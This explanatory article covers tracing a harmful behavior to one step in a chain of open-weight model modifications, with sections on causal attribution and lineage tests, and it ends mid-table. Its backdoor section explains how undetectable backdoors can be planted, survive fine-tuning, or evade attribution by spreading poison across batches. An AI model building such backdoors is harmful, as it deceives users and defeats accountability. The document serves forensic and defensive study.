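# Tracing a harmful behavior to one step in a chain of AI model modifications

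## How open-weight models are modified, and what an investigator has to establish

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies, researchers and hobbyists modify these models for their own purposes and often upload the new versions to public repositories such as Hugging Face, where others can modify them again. A modification chain is the sequence of changes, often made by people who have never been in contact, that leads from a base model to the model somebody uses. If that final model gives harmful answers, it may matter a good deal which change caused them. Step attribution is the process of identifying that change.

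A chain of modifications can quickly span several companies. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and VAIL, reports that NVIDIA trained its AceReason-Nemotron-7B model from a DeepSeek checkpoint, which was itself built on Qwen weights. Three companies in two countries had therefore contributed to the model by the time NVIDIA published it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe the difficulty as a supply-chain problem. Several parties may contribute to a closed model too, but they tend to work in a fairly centralized and coordinated way. An open-weight model more often goes through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. They say this makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a harmful behavior, such as a backdoor that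 stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input, and harder to determine who is accountable for the harm.

No one can recall a faulty open-weight model. When OpenAI's GPT-4o proved excessively sycophantic in April 2025, the company went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that it can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because others already have copies. Tracing a fault to one step can still help people identify which other models may have it. A fault introduced early in a chain may be present in every model built on that early checkpoint, while one introduced at the last step can affect only the resulting model and those built on it.

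### What each kind of step does to the weights

The weights, or parameters, of a language model are numbers arranged in matrices (rectangular tables). The model multiplies its input by these matrices as part of producing each word of output. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, stored in one or more files. Each step in a chain takes one or more checkpoints and produces a new one, and for most kinds of step a short formula describes what happens to each matrix.

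Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. If W is a matrix before the step and W′ the same matrix afterwards, then

W′ = W + ΔW

where ΔW, the weight difference, is everything the new training changed. In full fine-tuning any number may move, so ΔW has as many entries as W. Anyone who holds both checkpoints can get ΔW by subtraction, without knowing anything about the training data. The difference does carry some trace of that data, though. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis, calls these differences task vectors and shows that under standard assumptions they approximate gradients, meaning that they record the direction in which the training examples pushed the weights.

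A person can make a model harmful by fine-tuning it without intending to. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behavior in models that were fairly safe when released. Deliberate tampering takes little training. A few dozen updates have repeatedly undone state-of-the-art safety training, and public repositories hold thousands of text models that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

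Much fine-tuning now uses a shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. The original matrix stays frozen, and the training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product stands in for the full difference:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α sets the strength of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In Hu and colleagues' example with GPT-3, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

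A small adapter file can still change a model's behavior substantially. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. A rank-1 adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters.

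Whether an investigator can undo the step depends on how the modifier published the adapter. Some modifiers upload B and A as a separate file that the user loads beside the base model, so anyone can undo the step by leaving the file out. Others fold the adapter into the model by computing W + (α/r)BA once and uploading the sum. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting the product recovers the original matrix, but this requires the adapter. An investigator who has neither the adapter nor the parent checkpoint has only the full set of combined weights.

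A merge makes a new model by combining the weights of two or more parents, usually with no further training. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

W_merged = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + … + λₙWₙ, with λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ = 1

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) sets out when merging works. The parents need identical architectures so that their weights line up, and they should normally descend from the same pretrained checkpoint. The shared checkpoint matters because reordering a layer's internal units, and the adjoining weights to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Two models trained from scratch will therefore keep similar functions in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated weights, but fine-tunes of a common parent mostly keep the parent's ordering. Reordering also means that two files can look entirely different as lists of numbers and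 behave identically.

When the parents do share a starting checkpoint W, a little algebra turns the sum into

W_merged = W + λ₁ΔW₁ + … + λₙΔWₙ

so that a linear merge amounts to the common ancestor plus a diluted dose of every parent's fine-tuning. The doses can interact. Song and Zheng report that where the parents' changes overlap and pull in opposite directions, the merged model does worse on all the tasks involved. Several methods try to reduce this interference. TIES-Merging, as *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes it, trims away small changes, settles on one sign for each parameter and combines only the changes that agree with it. A merge of that sort is no longer a plain weighted sum of its parents.

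Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, give the basic recipe, which rounds each weight w to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

q = clip(round(w/s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1), and then ŵ = s(q − z)

Here b is the number of bits, s is the spacing of the grid, z is the code that stands for zero, and clipping keeps the code q within the available range. The model stores q and computes with ŵ. Groups of neighboring weights share one s and one z. With 4 bits there are sixteen codes. If s = 0.1 and z = 8, weights of 0.234 and 0.171 both get the code 10 and come back as 0.2, so the quantized file no longer contains any difference between them. Going from the usual 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to roughly a quarter.

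Quantization often barely changes how a model behaves, but this can't be assumed. The more careful methods choose their rounding by checking each layer's output on sample text, and a close match on that text guarantees little about other text. Zhao and colleagues took a small Llama model quantized to 3 bits and altered its quantized weights one layer at a time, always bringing the layer's output closer to the original on the sample text. In 413 of 560 cases, the model as a whole then got worse at predicting other text. Part of their explanation is that some inputs to a layer stay near zero on the sample text, so large rounding errors in the weights for those inputs do no visible damage until a different kind of text makes the inputs active.

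Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, either by setting individual weights to zero or by cutting out whole units or layers. The remaining weights keep their old values unless the modifier trains the model again. Distillation instead trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an older one, the teacher. The student may differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and no formula connects their weights.

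Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, pruning, merging, quantization and distillation among the modifications known to be able to impair a model's safety. An investigator therefore cannot rule out a step just because it was a merge or a compression.

### An invented chain

In a made-up case, a developer releases a base model, A. Two parties separately fine-tune it, producing B and C. A third party merges B and C into D, and a fourth publishes E, a 4-bit version of D. Someone then gives the same test prompts to all five models and counts the harmful answers from each.

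| Checkpoint | Who made it | Step | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | original developer | base model | 2% |
| B | first modifier | fine-tune of A | 3% |
| C | second modifier | fine-tune of A | 4% |
| D | third modifier | merge of B and C | 40% |
| E | fourth modifier | 4-bit quantization of D | 40% |

If the merge was linear, every weight in D lies between its values in B and C, but D's rate of harmful answers falls outside the range between theirs. Each model's maker also has a defense. The maker of E can point out that D was just as bad. The maker of D used no training data and only averaged two models that others had published. The makers of B and C can show test results within two percentage points of the base model's. Which of these defenses holds up depends on what it means for one step to have caused a behavior, and the table alone does not settle that.

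### What the investigator may hold

The table also assumes that the investigator has every checkpoint, which is unusual. An investigator who does can run the same prompts on each model, subtract neighboring checkpoints to get the weight differences, and try building variants of the chain with something left out. The training data and settings would also help, but the makers of real models document little of this.

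More often the investigator has only the last model, E. She has white-box access to it, so she can inspect its internal activity on any input, train it further, or compare its weights with those of public models she suspects are its ancestors. She cannot recover D from E, because rounding has destroyed the information needed to do so. Unless she finds A, B, C and D elsewhere, four rows of the table stay blank.

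With black-box access, an investigator can only send queries and read the responses. Some services return a probability for each possible next word, while others return only text. This matters because some tests, including the behavioral fingerprint that Chang and colleagues use, require the model's numerical output scores. The operator of a service may also have given the model standing instructions or connected it to a document search. Chang and colleagues note that such additions can change a model's behavior without changing which models its weights descend from. The investigator therefore has to rule out the operator's additions as the cause before attributing the behavior to any step in the chain.

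### Lineage, step attribution and responsibility

A model's lineage is the set of earlier checkpoints from which its weights derive. Under Cisco's published definitions, the Model Provenance Constitution, two models are related only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Fine-tuning, adapters, merging, quantization and pruning all count, as does distillation from a teacher, even though the student copies none of the teacher's weights. Having the same architecture, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces) or training data does not count. For example, neither Llama-2-7B nor Llama-2-13B descends from the other, although they share a name and a maker. Cisco's rule is to treat two models as unrelated when in doubt, on the reasoning that a false claim of descent can trigger a licensing accusation or a security alert, while later reviews may still catch a missed connection.

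Suppose we know for certain that E descends from D, and through D from B, C and A. That lineage would be the same whichever step introduced the harmful answers. Chang and colleagues point out that, in general, lineage evidence can identify a path along which a trait might have persisted, but does not establish that the model inherited it. Similar behavior does not establish shared lineage either, because two models with no common ancestor may behave alike if their makers used the same training data or trained them toward similar goals.

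*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) frames step attribution as a counterfactual question: how would the final model have behaved if the updates from one particular stage had never happened? The model's lineage gives the list of stages to ask about, but not the answer. That depends on how a model that went through every stage except that one would behave. Nobody made that model, so the investigator has to build it or estimate its behavior.

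Responsibility is harder still to establish, because it depends partly on people's conduct. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) discusses the problem of "many hands", in which it becomes unclear who caused what because many people contributed to a system. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper, described the problem under that name in 1996. The paper adopts an account of blame that requires both causing harm and being at fault, for example through intent, recklessness or negligence. A modifier who fine-tuned a model on ordinary customer-service transcripts, tested it properly and published the results might therefore have made the decisive change without doing anything wrong.

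Conversely, Cooper and colleagues observe that societies sometimes hold a party accountable for harm it did not directly cause, because it can pay, can explain what happened, or holds a certain position in an organization. A company that offers E to the public could have to answer for E's output on these grounds even if nobody finds out which step caused it.

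## What it means for one step to have caused a behavior

Zhang and colleagues turn their counterfactual question about a training stage into a formula. Let θ_K be the model's parameters after all K training updates. Let S be the set of updates that make up the suspect stage, and θ_K(0_S) the parameters the model would have ended up with if training had left out those updates and carried on with the rest. Pick a score γ that measures the behavior on an input x. The effect of the stage is then

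τ = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

The experiments usually use the log-likelihood as the score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so a positive effect means that the stage helped. For a harmful behavior, the score could be the share of harmful answers, and a positive effect would mean that the stage made harmful answers more common.

The definition comes from the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians use to analyze medical trials. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient. Both outcomes are easier to observe for a model, because someone with the data and settings can rerun the training without the stage in question and check whether the behavior still appears.

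Skipping a stage, as the definition requires, usually produces a different model from subtracting that stage's weight difference from the final model. Each later update depends on the weights it starts from, so skipping a stage would somewhat change the updates that follow. Subtraction leaves those updates as they were. For a linear merge, which only adds up weight differences, the two methods give the same result.

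### Estimating the effect without retraining

Rerunning everything after a suspect stage can take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an estimate, the AA-Score (accountability attribution score), which they calculate from records of the actual training run.

Update t shifts the parameters by −ηv, where η is the learning rate and v is the velocity, a decaying sum of recent gradients that the optimizer keeps. It also changes the velocity. Immediately after the update, these two changes are the exact difference between having made it and having skipped it, so no estimate is needed yet.

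The difference then affects every later update, because a model with slightly different parameters gets slightly different gradients. The curvature of the loss (the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives) gives a first approximation of how much the gradients differ. For each later update, the method combines this curvature with the learning rate, momentum and weight decay in one matrix. It then multiplies the initial difference by these matrices in turn to carry it forward to the end of training. The result, E_t, estimates how far update t moved the final parameters.

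To relate parameters to behavior, the method takes the gradient of the score at the final model, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each parameter. The dot product of this gradient with E_t estimates the effect of update t, and summing these estimates over all the updates in a stage gives the stage's AA-Score. E_t does not depend on the input or the choice of score, so an investigator can compute it once and reuse it for any behavior.

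Suppose a model has a single parameter and is trained without momentum or weight decay, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2. Each later update then multiplies the difference in the parameter by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so an initial difference of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.05 after ten updates. If the score rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter, the estimated effect on the score is about 0.16. If the curvature is −2 instead, the factor is 1.2, and the same initial difference grows to about 3.1 after ten updates.

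### How well the estimate matches retraining

Zhang and colleagues checked AA-Score by retraining models with the stage left out. They trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tampered with the training in several ways. In one run they removed every 4 from the data and inserted a single 4 at one update, in another they mislabeled five consecutive batches, and in a third they trained in three stages on images at different rotations. The correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining averaged about 0.95. They also adapted an existing method for tracing influence to individual training examples so that it worked on stages. It scored 0.94, so AA-Score's fuller account of the optimizer made little difference here.

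Harder tasks gave more uneven results. On CelebA, where a network learns to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the correlations for three successive stages were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. On CivilComments, where a Gemma-3 language model is fine-tuned to spot toxic comments, the correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. On a chest X-ray task, they were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74.

Each of these correlations is across test examples for a single stage. An estimate that was always half the true effect would still correlate perfectly. High values therefore show that the method can identify which inputs a stage affected most, but an investigator comparing stages needs more than that. A separate experiment comes closer to testing such comparisons. The researchers split a CivilComments run into ten stages and used AA-Score to find the stages that had most increased the model's tendency to pick up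 on religious identity terms when it was supposed to judge toxicity. Retraining without the top three reduced the tendency, and retraining without the two stages that had negative scores increased it.

The method worked less well when an attacker spread poisoned examples across all the training batches. The researchers tested it with a standard backdoor attack on an image classifier. The scores clearly separated poisoned batches from clean ones when only some were poisoned. Once every batch contained poisoned examples, the scores still showed signs of the backdoor but no longer distinguished good batches from bad. The researchers recommend methods that work on individual examples for such cases. In a modification chain, one party's entire fine-tune would normally count as a single stage, so mixing poison into all its batches wouldn't necessarily hide which stage was responsible. An attacker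 who controlled several accounts could presumably spread the poison over several fine-tunes, but the experiment didn't test that.

There is also a mathematical limit on how far the estimate can go wrong:

|τ − estimate| ≤ (L D² / 2) · e^(2ηΛ(K − min S))

D is the total size of the pushes that the stage gave the model, L is a constant that reflects the curvature of the loss and the score, and Λ measures how unstable the training is. K − min S is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, and the bound loosens exponentially as this number grows. If ηΛ is 0.001, a thousand updates multiply the bound by about 7, and five thousand by about 22,000. The real error may be far smaller than the bound, but the guarantee is still weakest for the base model's developer and the earliest modifiers, and strongest for whoever trained last. The CelebA correlations fit that pattern,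 but the X-ray correlations do not, because their worst result is in the last stage.

When strangers made the modifications in a chain, getting the records is probably a bigger obstacle than the bound. AA-Score requires the sequence of parameters, the optimizer's internal state and the settings for the whole run, and someone has to decide before training starts to save them. Saving them made training the image networks roughly three to six times slower, but added only 10 to 20 percent to the time for LoRA fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an investigator without these records might reconstruct the path from major checkpoints, with some loss of accuracy. They leave open whether the method can work on large models; the largest in their timing tests had 410 million parameters. Their formulas also assume a single sequence of updates by one type of optimizer. Fine-tuning with Adam,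 a very common alternative, would require different matrices, and the formulas don't cover merging models.

### Solving the invented chain

In the invented chain, D is a merge of B and C, two fine-tunes of the base model A, and E is a quantized copy of D. Assume that the merge was linear, with equal weights. An investigator who has A, B and C can then build every counterfactual version of D exactly and without any training. To leave out C's update, for instance, she merges B with A instead of with C. Suppose that she gets these results:

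| Models merged | Updates present | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | neither | 2% |
| B and A | B's only | 3% |
| A and C | C's only | 4% |
| B and C | both | 40% |

The last step, quantization, had no effect on this behavior, as E's maker says, because D and E both score 40%. B's update adds 1 point on its own and C's adds 2, but together they add 38. Almost all of the harm comes from the combination, and the usual methods for identifying a cause differ quite a lot in how they treat combinations.

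The simplest method is to go through the checkpoints in order and stop at the first bad one. Here that is D, so the cause is the merge. This requires only the published checkpoints, and it works well if one step did all the damage and the damage was visible at once. But the answer depends on the order of the steps. Suppose there had been no merge, and the two modifiers had instead added their half-strength updates to the same file one after the other. If B's modifier went first, the model would go from 2% to 3% to 40%, and the cause would be C's update. If C's modifier went first, the cause would be B's update, even though the final weights are identical in all three histories.

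A second approach is the "but for" test from law, under which a step is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Without B's update the rate is 4%, without C's it is 3%, and without the merge users would have had B or C alone, at 3% or 4%. All three steps are therefore causes. Zhang and colleagues' definition applies the same test but also measures how much the rate would fall. It assigns 36 points to B's update and 37 to C's, a total of 73, although the rate rose by only 38. Each figure correctly states how much better the model would be without that update, but the figures are not shares of the blame.

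The but-for test can also count too many things as causes. There would have been no chain if A had never been released, so the test counts A's release as a cause of the behavior. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, treat this as a matter of choosing a model of the situation. Someone asking whether lightning or an arsonist started a forest fire will normally take the oxygen in the air for granted. In their framework, a claim about causes is true or false only relative to the chosen model, and they think that disputes about causes, including legal ones, are often really disputes about which model fits. A's developer can reasonably ask for the release of A to be treated as background, like the oxygen. That would be harder to accept if A had already contained the harmful behavior.

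A worse problem arises when more than one update is sufficient to cause the harm. Suppose instead that the merge scores 40% with B's update alone, 40% with C's alone and 40% with both, perhaps because both modifiers had removed the same safeguards. Removing either update now makes no difference, so neither passes the test, and the harm seems to have no cause. Halpern and Pearl deal with this by allowing the test to run under a contingency. If C's update had been missing, removing B's would have changed the score, so B's update is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is C's.

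If any contingency were allowed, bystanders would count as causes, so most later work on the definition has restricted which contingencies are allowed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets an investigator hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Because C's update was present, she cannot suppose it absent while testing B's. The outcome changes only if she removes both updates, so the pair is the cause and each update is "part of a cause". Both modifiers remain implicated under either definition, as they should. In the original chain, where the harm needs both updates, the definitions don't conflict, because Halpern proves that anything that passes the plain "but for" test is a cause under all three versions of the definition.

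Halpern's rule is most useful when one step causes an outcome that a later step would otherwise have caused. In his standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. Something similar could easily happen to a model. One modifier strips its safeguards, and the next, unaware of this, runs the same recipe when there is nothing left to remove. If the first modifier had done nothing, the final model would have been just as bad, so the first step fails the "but for" test. But the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the second step removed nothing. Given that, the safeguards would have survived without the first step, so the first step is the cause. To know that the second step removed nothing, she needs a test of the checkpoint between the two steps.

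A third approach divides the harm into shares, using a method the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting a group's winnings among its members. The method adds the updates one at a time, records how much each raises the harm when it enters, and averages over every possible order. B's update adds 1 point if it enters first (2% to 3%) and 36 if it enters second (4% to 40%), for an average of 18.5. C's adds 2 or 37, for an average of 19.5. The shares sum to 38 points, the full rise from 2% to 40%.

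This averaging may be a fair way to split a bill, but it assumes that every order deserves equal weight and that someone has already decided which steps to include. The merge has no share above because only the two updates were included. If the merge is counted as a third participant, and users would have had A without it, the shares become about 12 points for B's update, 13 for C's and 13 for the merge. The averaging also hides whether the harm needs both updates or either one is enough by itself. Each update gets 19 points in both cases, but removing one repairs the model only if the harm needs both.

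The four-row table contains more information than any of the three answers drawn from it. An investigator who can build the table would do better to report it and let others choose a rule that suits their purpose. But the number of rows doubles with each additional step, so ten steps would need 1,024 models.

### Introducing, activating and unmasking

Even the full table does not show what each step contributed. A step introduces a behavior if it puts into the weights what the model needs to produce it. A step activates a behavior if earlier changes had prepared the model for the behavior but the model did not show it until this step supplied the missing piece. A step unmasks a behavior if the model could already produce it and the step removed something, such as safety training, that was suppressing it.

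Someone who only looks for the first bad checkpoint can't tell these cases apart. Suppose a base model learns from web text how to write convincing scam emails, its developer trains it to refuse, and a later fine-tune on harmless customer-service transcripts makes it stop refusing. The scam emails first appear after the fine-tune and wouldn't have appeared without it, but the transcripts contain nothing about scams.

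Leaving out two steps at once can distinguish unmasking from activation. Without the safety training and the customer-service fine-tune, the model would still write scam emails because it could already write them before either step, which points to unmasking. With activation, leaving out both the preparing step and the activating step gives a harmless model. The activating step need not be a fine-tune, since researchers have prepared models in which quantization reveals the hidden behavior.

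The invented chain could be a case of any of these. Perhaps B's modifier planted a dormant behavior and C's update happened to supply what it needed to appear, or the other way round. Or perhaps A had two overlapping safeguards and each update disabled one, in which case the harmful material came from A and both modifiers only helped expose it. All of these possibilities produce the same four numbers. If A's developer also released a version from before its safety training, a high rate of harmful answers from that version would favor unmasking, although it wouldn't prove that D's harmful answers came from the same material.

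### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Anyone could count the harmful answers discussed so far, but a deliberate attacker would rather plant a behavior that appears only when triggered. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such behavior can be impossible to find in practice. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers a model that performs well on every test, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can tell any applicant how to alter a few digits of the application so that the model approves it.

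"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from one trained honestly. The paper proves this in two forms, and the difference matters for an investigator. One form covers black-box access and applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and tampered models differ, however many times they query both. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. This method isn't designed to hide the added component from someone who reads the weights.

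The other form holds even against an investigator with the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain networks with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights in these networks are random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker trains honestly on the client's data but chooses the random numbers so that they follow a faint pattern along a secret direction. Shifting an input along that direction flips the model's answer. For one type of network, finding the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For another, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

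The lattice assumption behind the backdoor proof still stands, although AI systems have recently broken several other long-standing hardness assumptions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, without that structure. According to CIRG, Anthropic reported no better attack on these, and some of its other results strengthen the case that they are secure. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but described them as unrelated to the lattice results.

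Fine-tuning by later modifiers can fail to destroy a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change at all under gradient descent. Converting the whole model this way would give the attacker away, because the next person in the chain would find that the model couldn't learn anything. An attacker would want to protect only the backdoor and leave the rest trainable. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent, but the paper leaves open whether the version hidden from white-box inspection can be made to survive it.

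Two later papers examine what a defender can do instead. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for removing backdoors without detecting them. It works when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial rule, or a "Fourier-heavy" one (roughly, one that a limited number of simple periodic patterns can describe). The method protects the user but doesn't help trace the attacker, because it works the same way whether or not the model had a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that defense can be possible in principle but require too much computation. It also finds that, under some conditions, defending a small decision tree is easier than learning it.

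Goldwasser and colleagues call their theorems "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" when one party trains a model for another. A clean test result therefore cannot clear anyone who modified the model. Publishing the data and code cannot clear them either, unless they also prove that they generated the random numbers honestly. Nobody has proved the white-box version for large language models, whose makers train every layer, so inspecting their weights may still be useful. The theorems also don't apply to a model like D, whose misbehavior is plainly visible.

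They also allow an investigation after the fact. If the bank has kept a fraudulent application that its model approved, it can run that application through every earlier checkpoint it can find and see where the approvals begin, without needing the key. This would give the bank good evidence of which step planted the backdoor. In the white-box construction, comparing the original and altered forms of a single application would even reveal the key, because the attacker makes the same shift every time. The bank might still suspect the wrong party, since only the random numbers are tampered with in that construction, and the modifier may have got them from somebody else's software.

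## Experiments that infer ancestry from the weights

An investigator must know which earlier checkpoints a model came from before she can run a harmful prompt through them, and the model's page may not list them. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their parentage. If she has the model's weights, though, she can compare them with those of public models to look for relatives.

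### Why relatives have similar weights

To compare two weight matrices, researchers often use cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. For two independent random matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, it typically differs from zero by about 0.0002. Developers usually start training a base model from random numbers. Training changes the weights a great deal, but separately trained models start from different random numbers, so they remain mostly dissimilar.

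Fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that the parents of a merge, which are usually fine-tunes of one base, have cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. The similarity decreases gradually over several steps. In a family of 21 models, Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the distance separating two models' weights and the number of steps separating them in the family tree.

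The reordering of hidden units that can spoil a merge can also hide a relative from a plain comparison. Take a layer with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

output = 2·f(3x) + 5·f(x)

A layer with two units might compute 2·f(3x) + 5·f(x), where f is a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping the units gives 5·f(x) + 2·f(3x), which is the same function, but the stored input weights change from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and the output weights from (2, 5) to (5, 2). The cosine similarity between the two sets of four weights is only 0.67. In a layer with thousands of units, reordering can remove nearly all of the similarity.

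Weights can be rearranged by accident. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the standard software for converting Llama-type models to GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, rearranges some rows of the attention matrices. Their tool has to reverse this before comparing weights.

A good test therefore either matches up the two models' units first or uses an invariant, a quantity that doesn't depend on the order of the units. In the small example, multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11 in both versions.

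### Independence tests and what their p-values mean

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. If they did, the test treats them as independent, even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other.

The simplest version of the test relies on the fact that reordering a model's units doesn't change the function it computes. The investigator shuffles one model's units 99 times to make 99 equivalent copies, then measures how closely the original and each copy resemble the second model. If the two models started independently, the original order is just one more random order, so the original is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in resemblance. If it ranks first, the p-value is 0.01, because that would happen by chance 1 time in 100.

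A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models are independent. It is not the chance that the models are independent, which also depends on how plausible a link was beforehand. This distinction matters a good deal when the result is used as legal evidence. A p-value also doesn't measure how much of one model comes from the other.

With T shuffled copies, the p-value can't go below 1/(T + 1), so very small values would need an enormous number of shuffles. Zhu and colleagues avoid shuffling by pairing each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In independent models, the pairing is a random order, so they can calculate the p-value from a known formula for how often a random order resembles the original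 one by chance.

A language model is a stack of similar blocks, and each block gives its own p-value. These p-values are independent if the models are, so the researchers can combine them with Fisher's method, a standard technique. Thirty-two p-values of 0.01 combine to a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. The tests identified all 69 pairs that were related according to public documentation. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose weights had been trained on 750 billion more tokens (pieces of text) since Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Llama 2-70B. Comparing outputs was less reliable, because CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than two independently trained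 models' predictions differed from each other.

For related pairs, the tables often give a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. This is roughly the smallest number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can represent, so it shouldn't be read as a measured probability. A mislabeled file or a mistake in the code is far more likely than one chance in 10³⁰⁸, so past a certain point a smaller p-value doesn't reduce the remaining doubt, which is about the files, the code and the assumptions.

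The main assumption is that the initial random weights and the training method treated all hidden units alike. Standard optimizers such as Adam satisfy this, but a method that gave each unit a learning rate based on its position would not. Only one of the two models has to meet the assumption, so a developer who knows how she trained her own model can rely on a low p-value without trusting the other model's maker. A high p-value doesn't show that the models are unrelated, because reordering may have hidden the resemblance.

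Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that allows for reordering of the hidden units. Many language models compute two numbers for each hidden unit, a "gate" value and an "up" value, and multiply them, so any reordering has to move both together. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once by gate values and once by up values. The two pairings agree if the models are related and would otherwise agree only by chance.

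Nobody has proved that this second test gives true p-values, but its results behaved like them. On 141 independent pairs, the results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and on every related pair the result was essentially zero. The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four points in training. One of the second test's four results was 0.027, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but the researchers ran four kinds of test at each point, and chance would produce about one result below 0.05 among sixteen.

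The second test can also compare models of different sizes and trace individual parts of one model to the other. Meta had disclosed that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues worked out which of the larger model's 32 blocks had probably supplied each of the smaller model's 28. Within the first block, the 8,192 remaining hidden units were scattered across the original 14,336.

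### Residual and spectral signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use an invariant instead of matching up hidden units. Each block of a language model adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and in the simplest case two matrices compute the correction. W_in feeds the hidden units, and W_out turns their activity into the block's output. The researchers ignore the nonlinear function in between and multiply the matrices:

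M = W_out W_in

Every entry of M is a sum over the hidden units, like the 11 in the earlier example, so their order makes no difference.

M can't serve as a signature by itself, because training gives it a similar feature in unrelated models: an unusually large total along the diagonal. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal value from each diagonal entry:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

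tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows in M, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of R, averaged over matching blocks.

They tested the score on 52 pairs of small networks and on 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters each. On both sets it had an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen related pair a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. These are the average scores for the language models:

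| Second model's relation to the first | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
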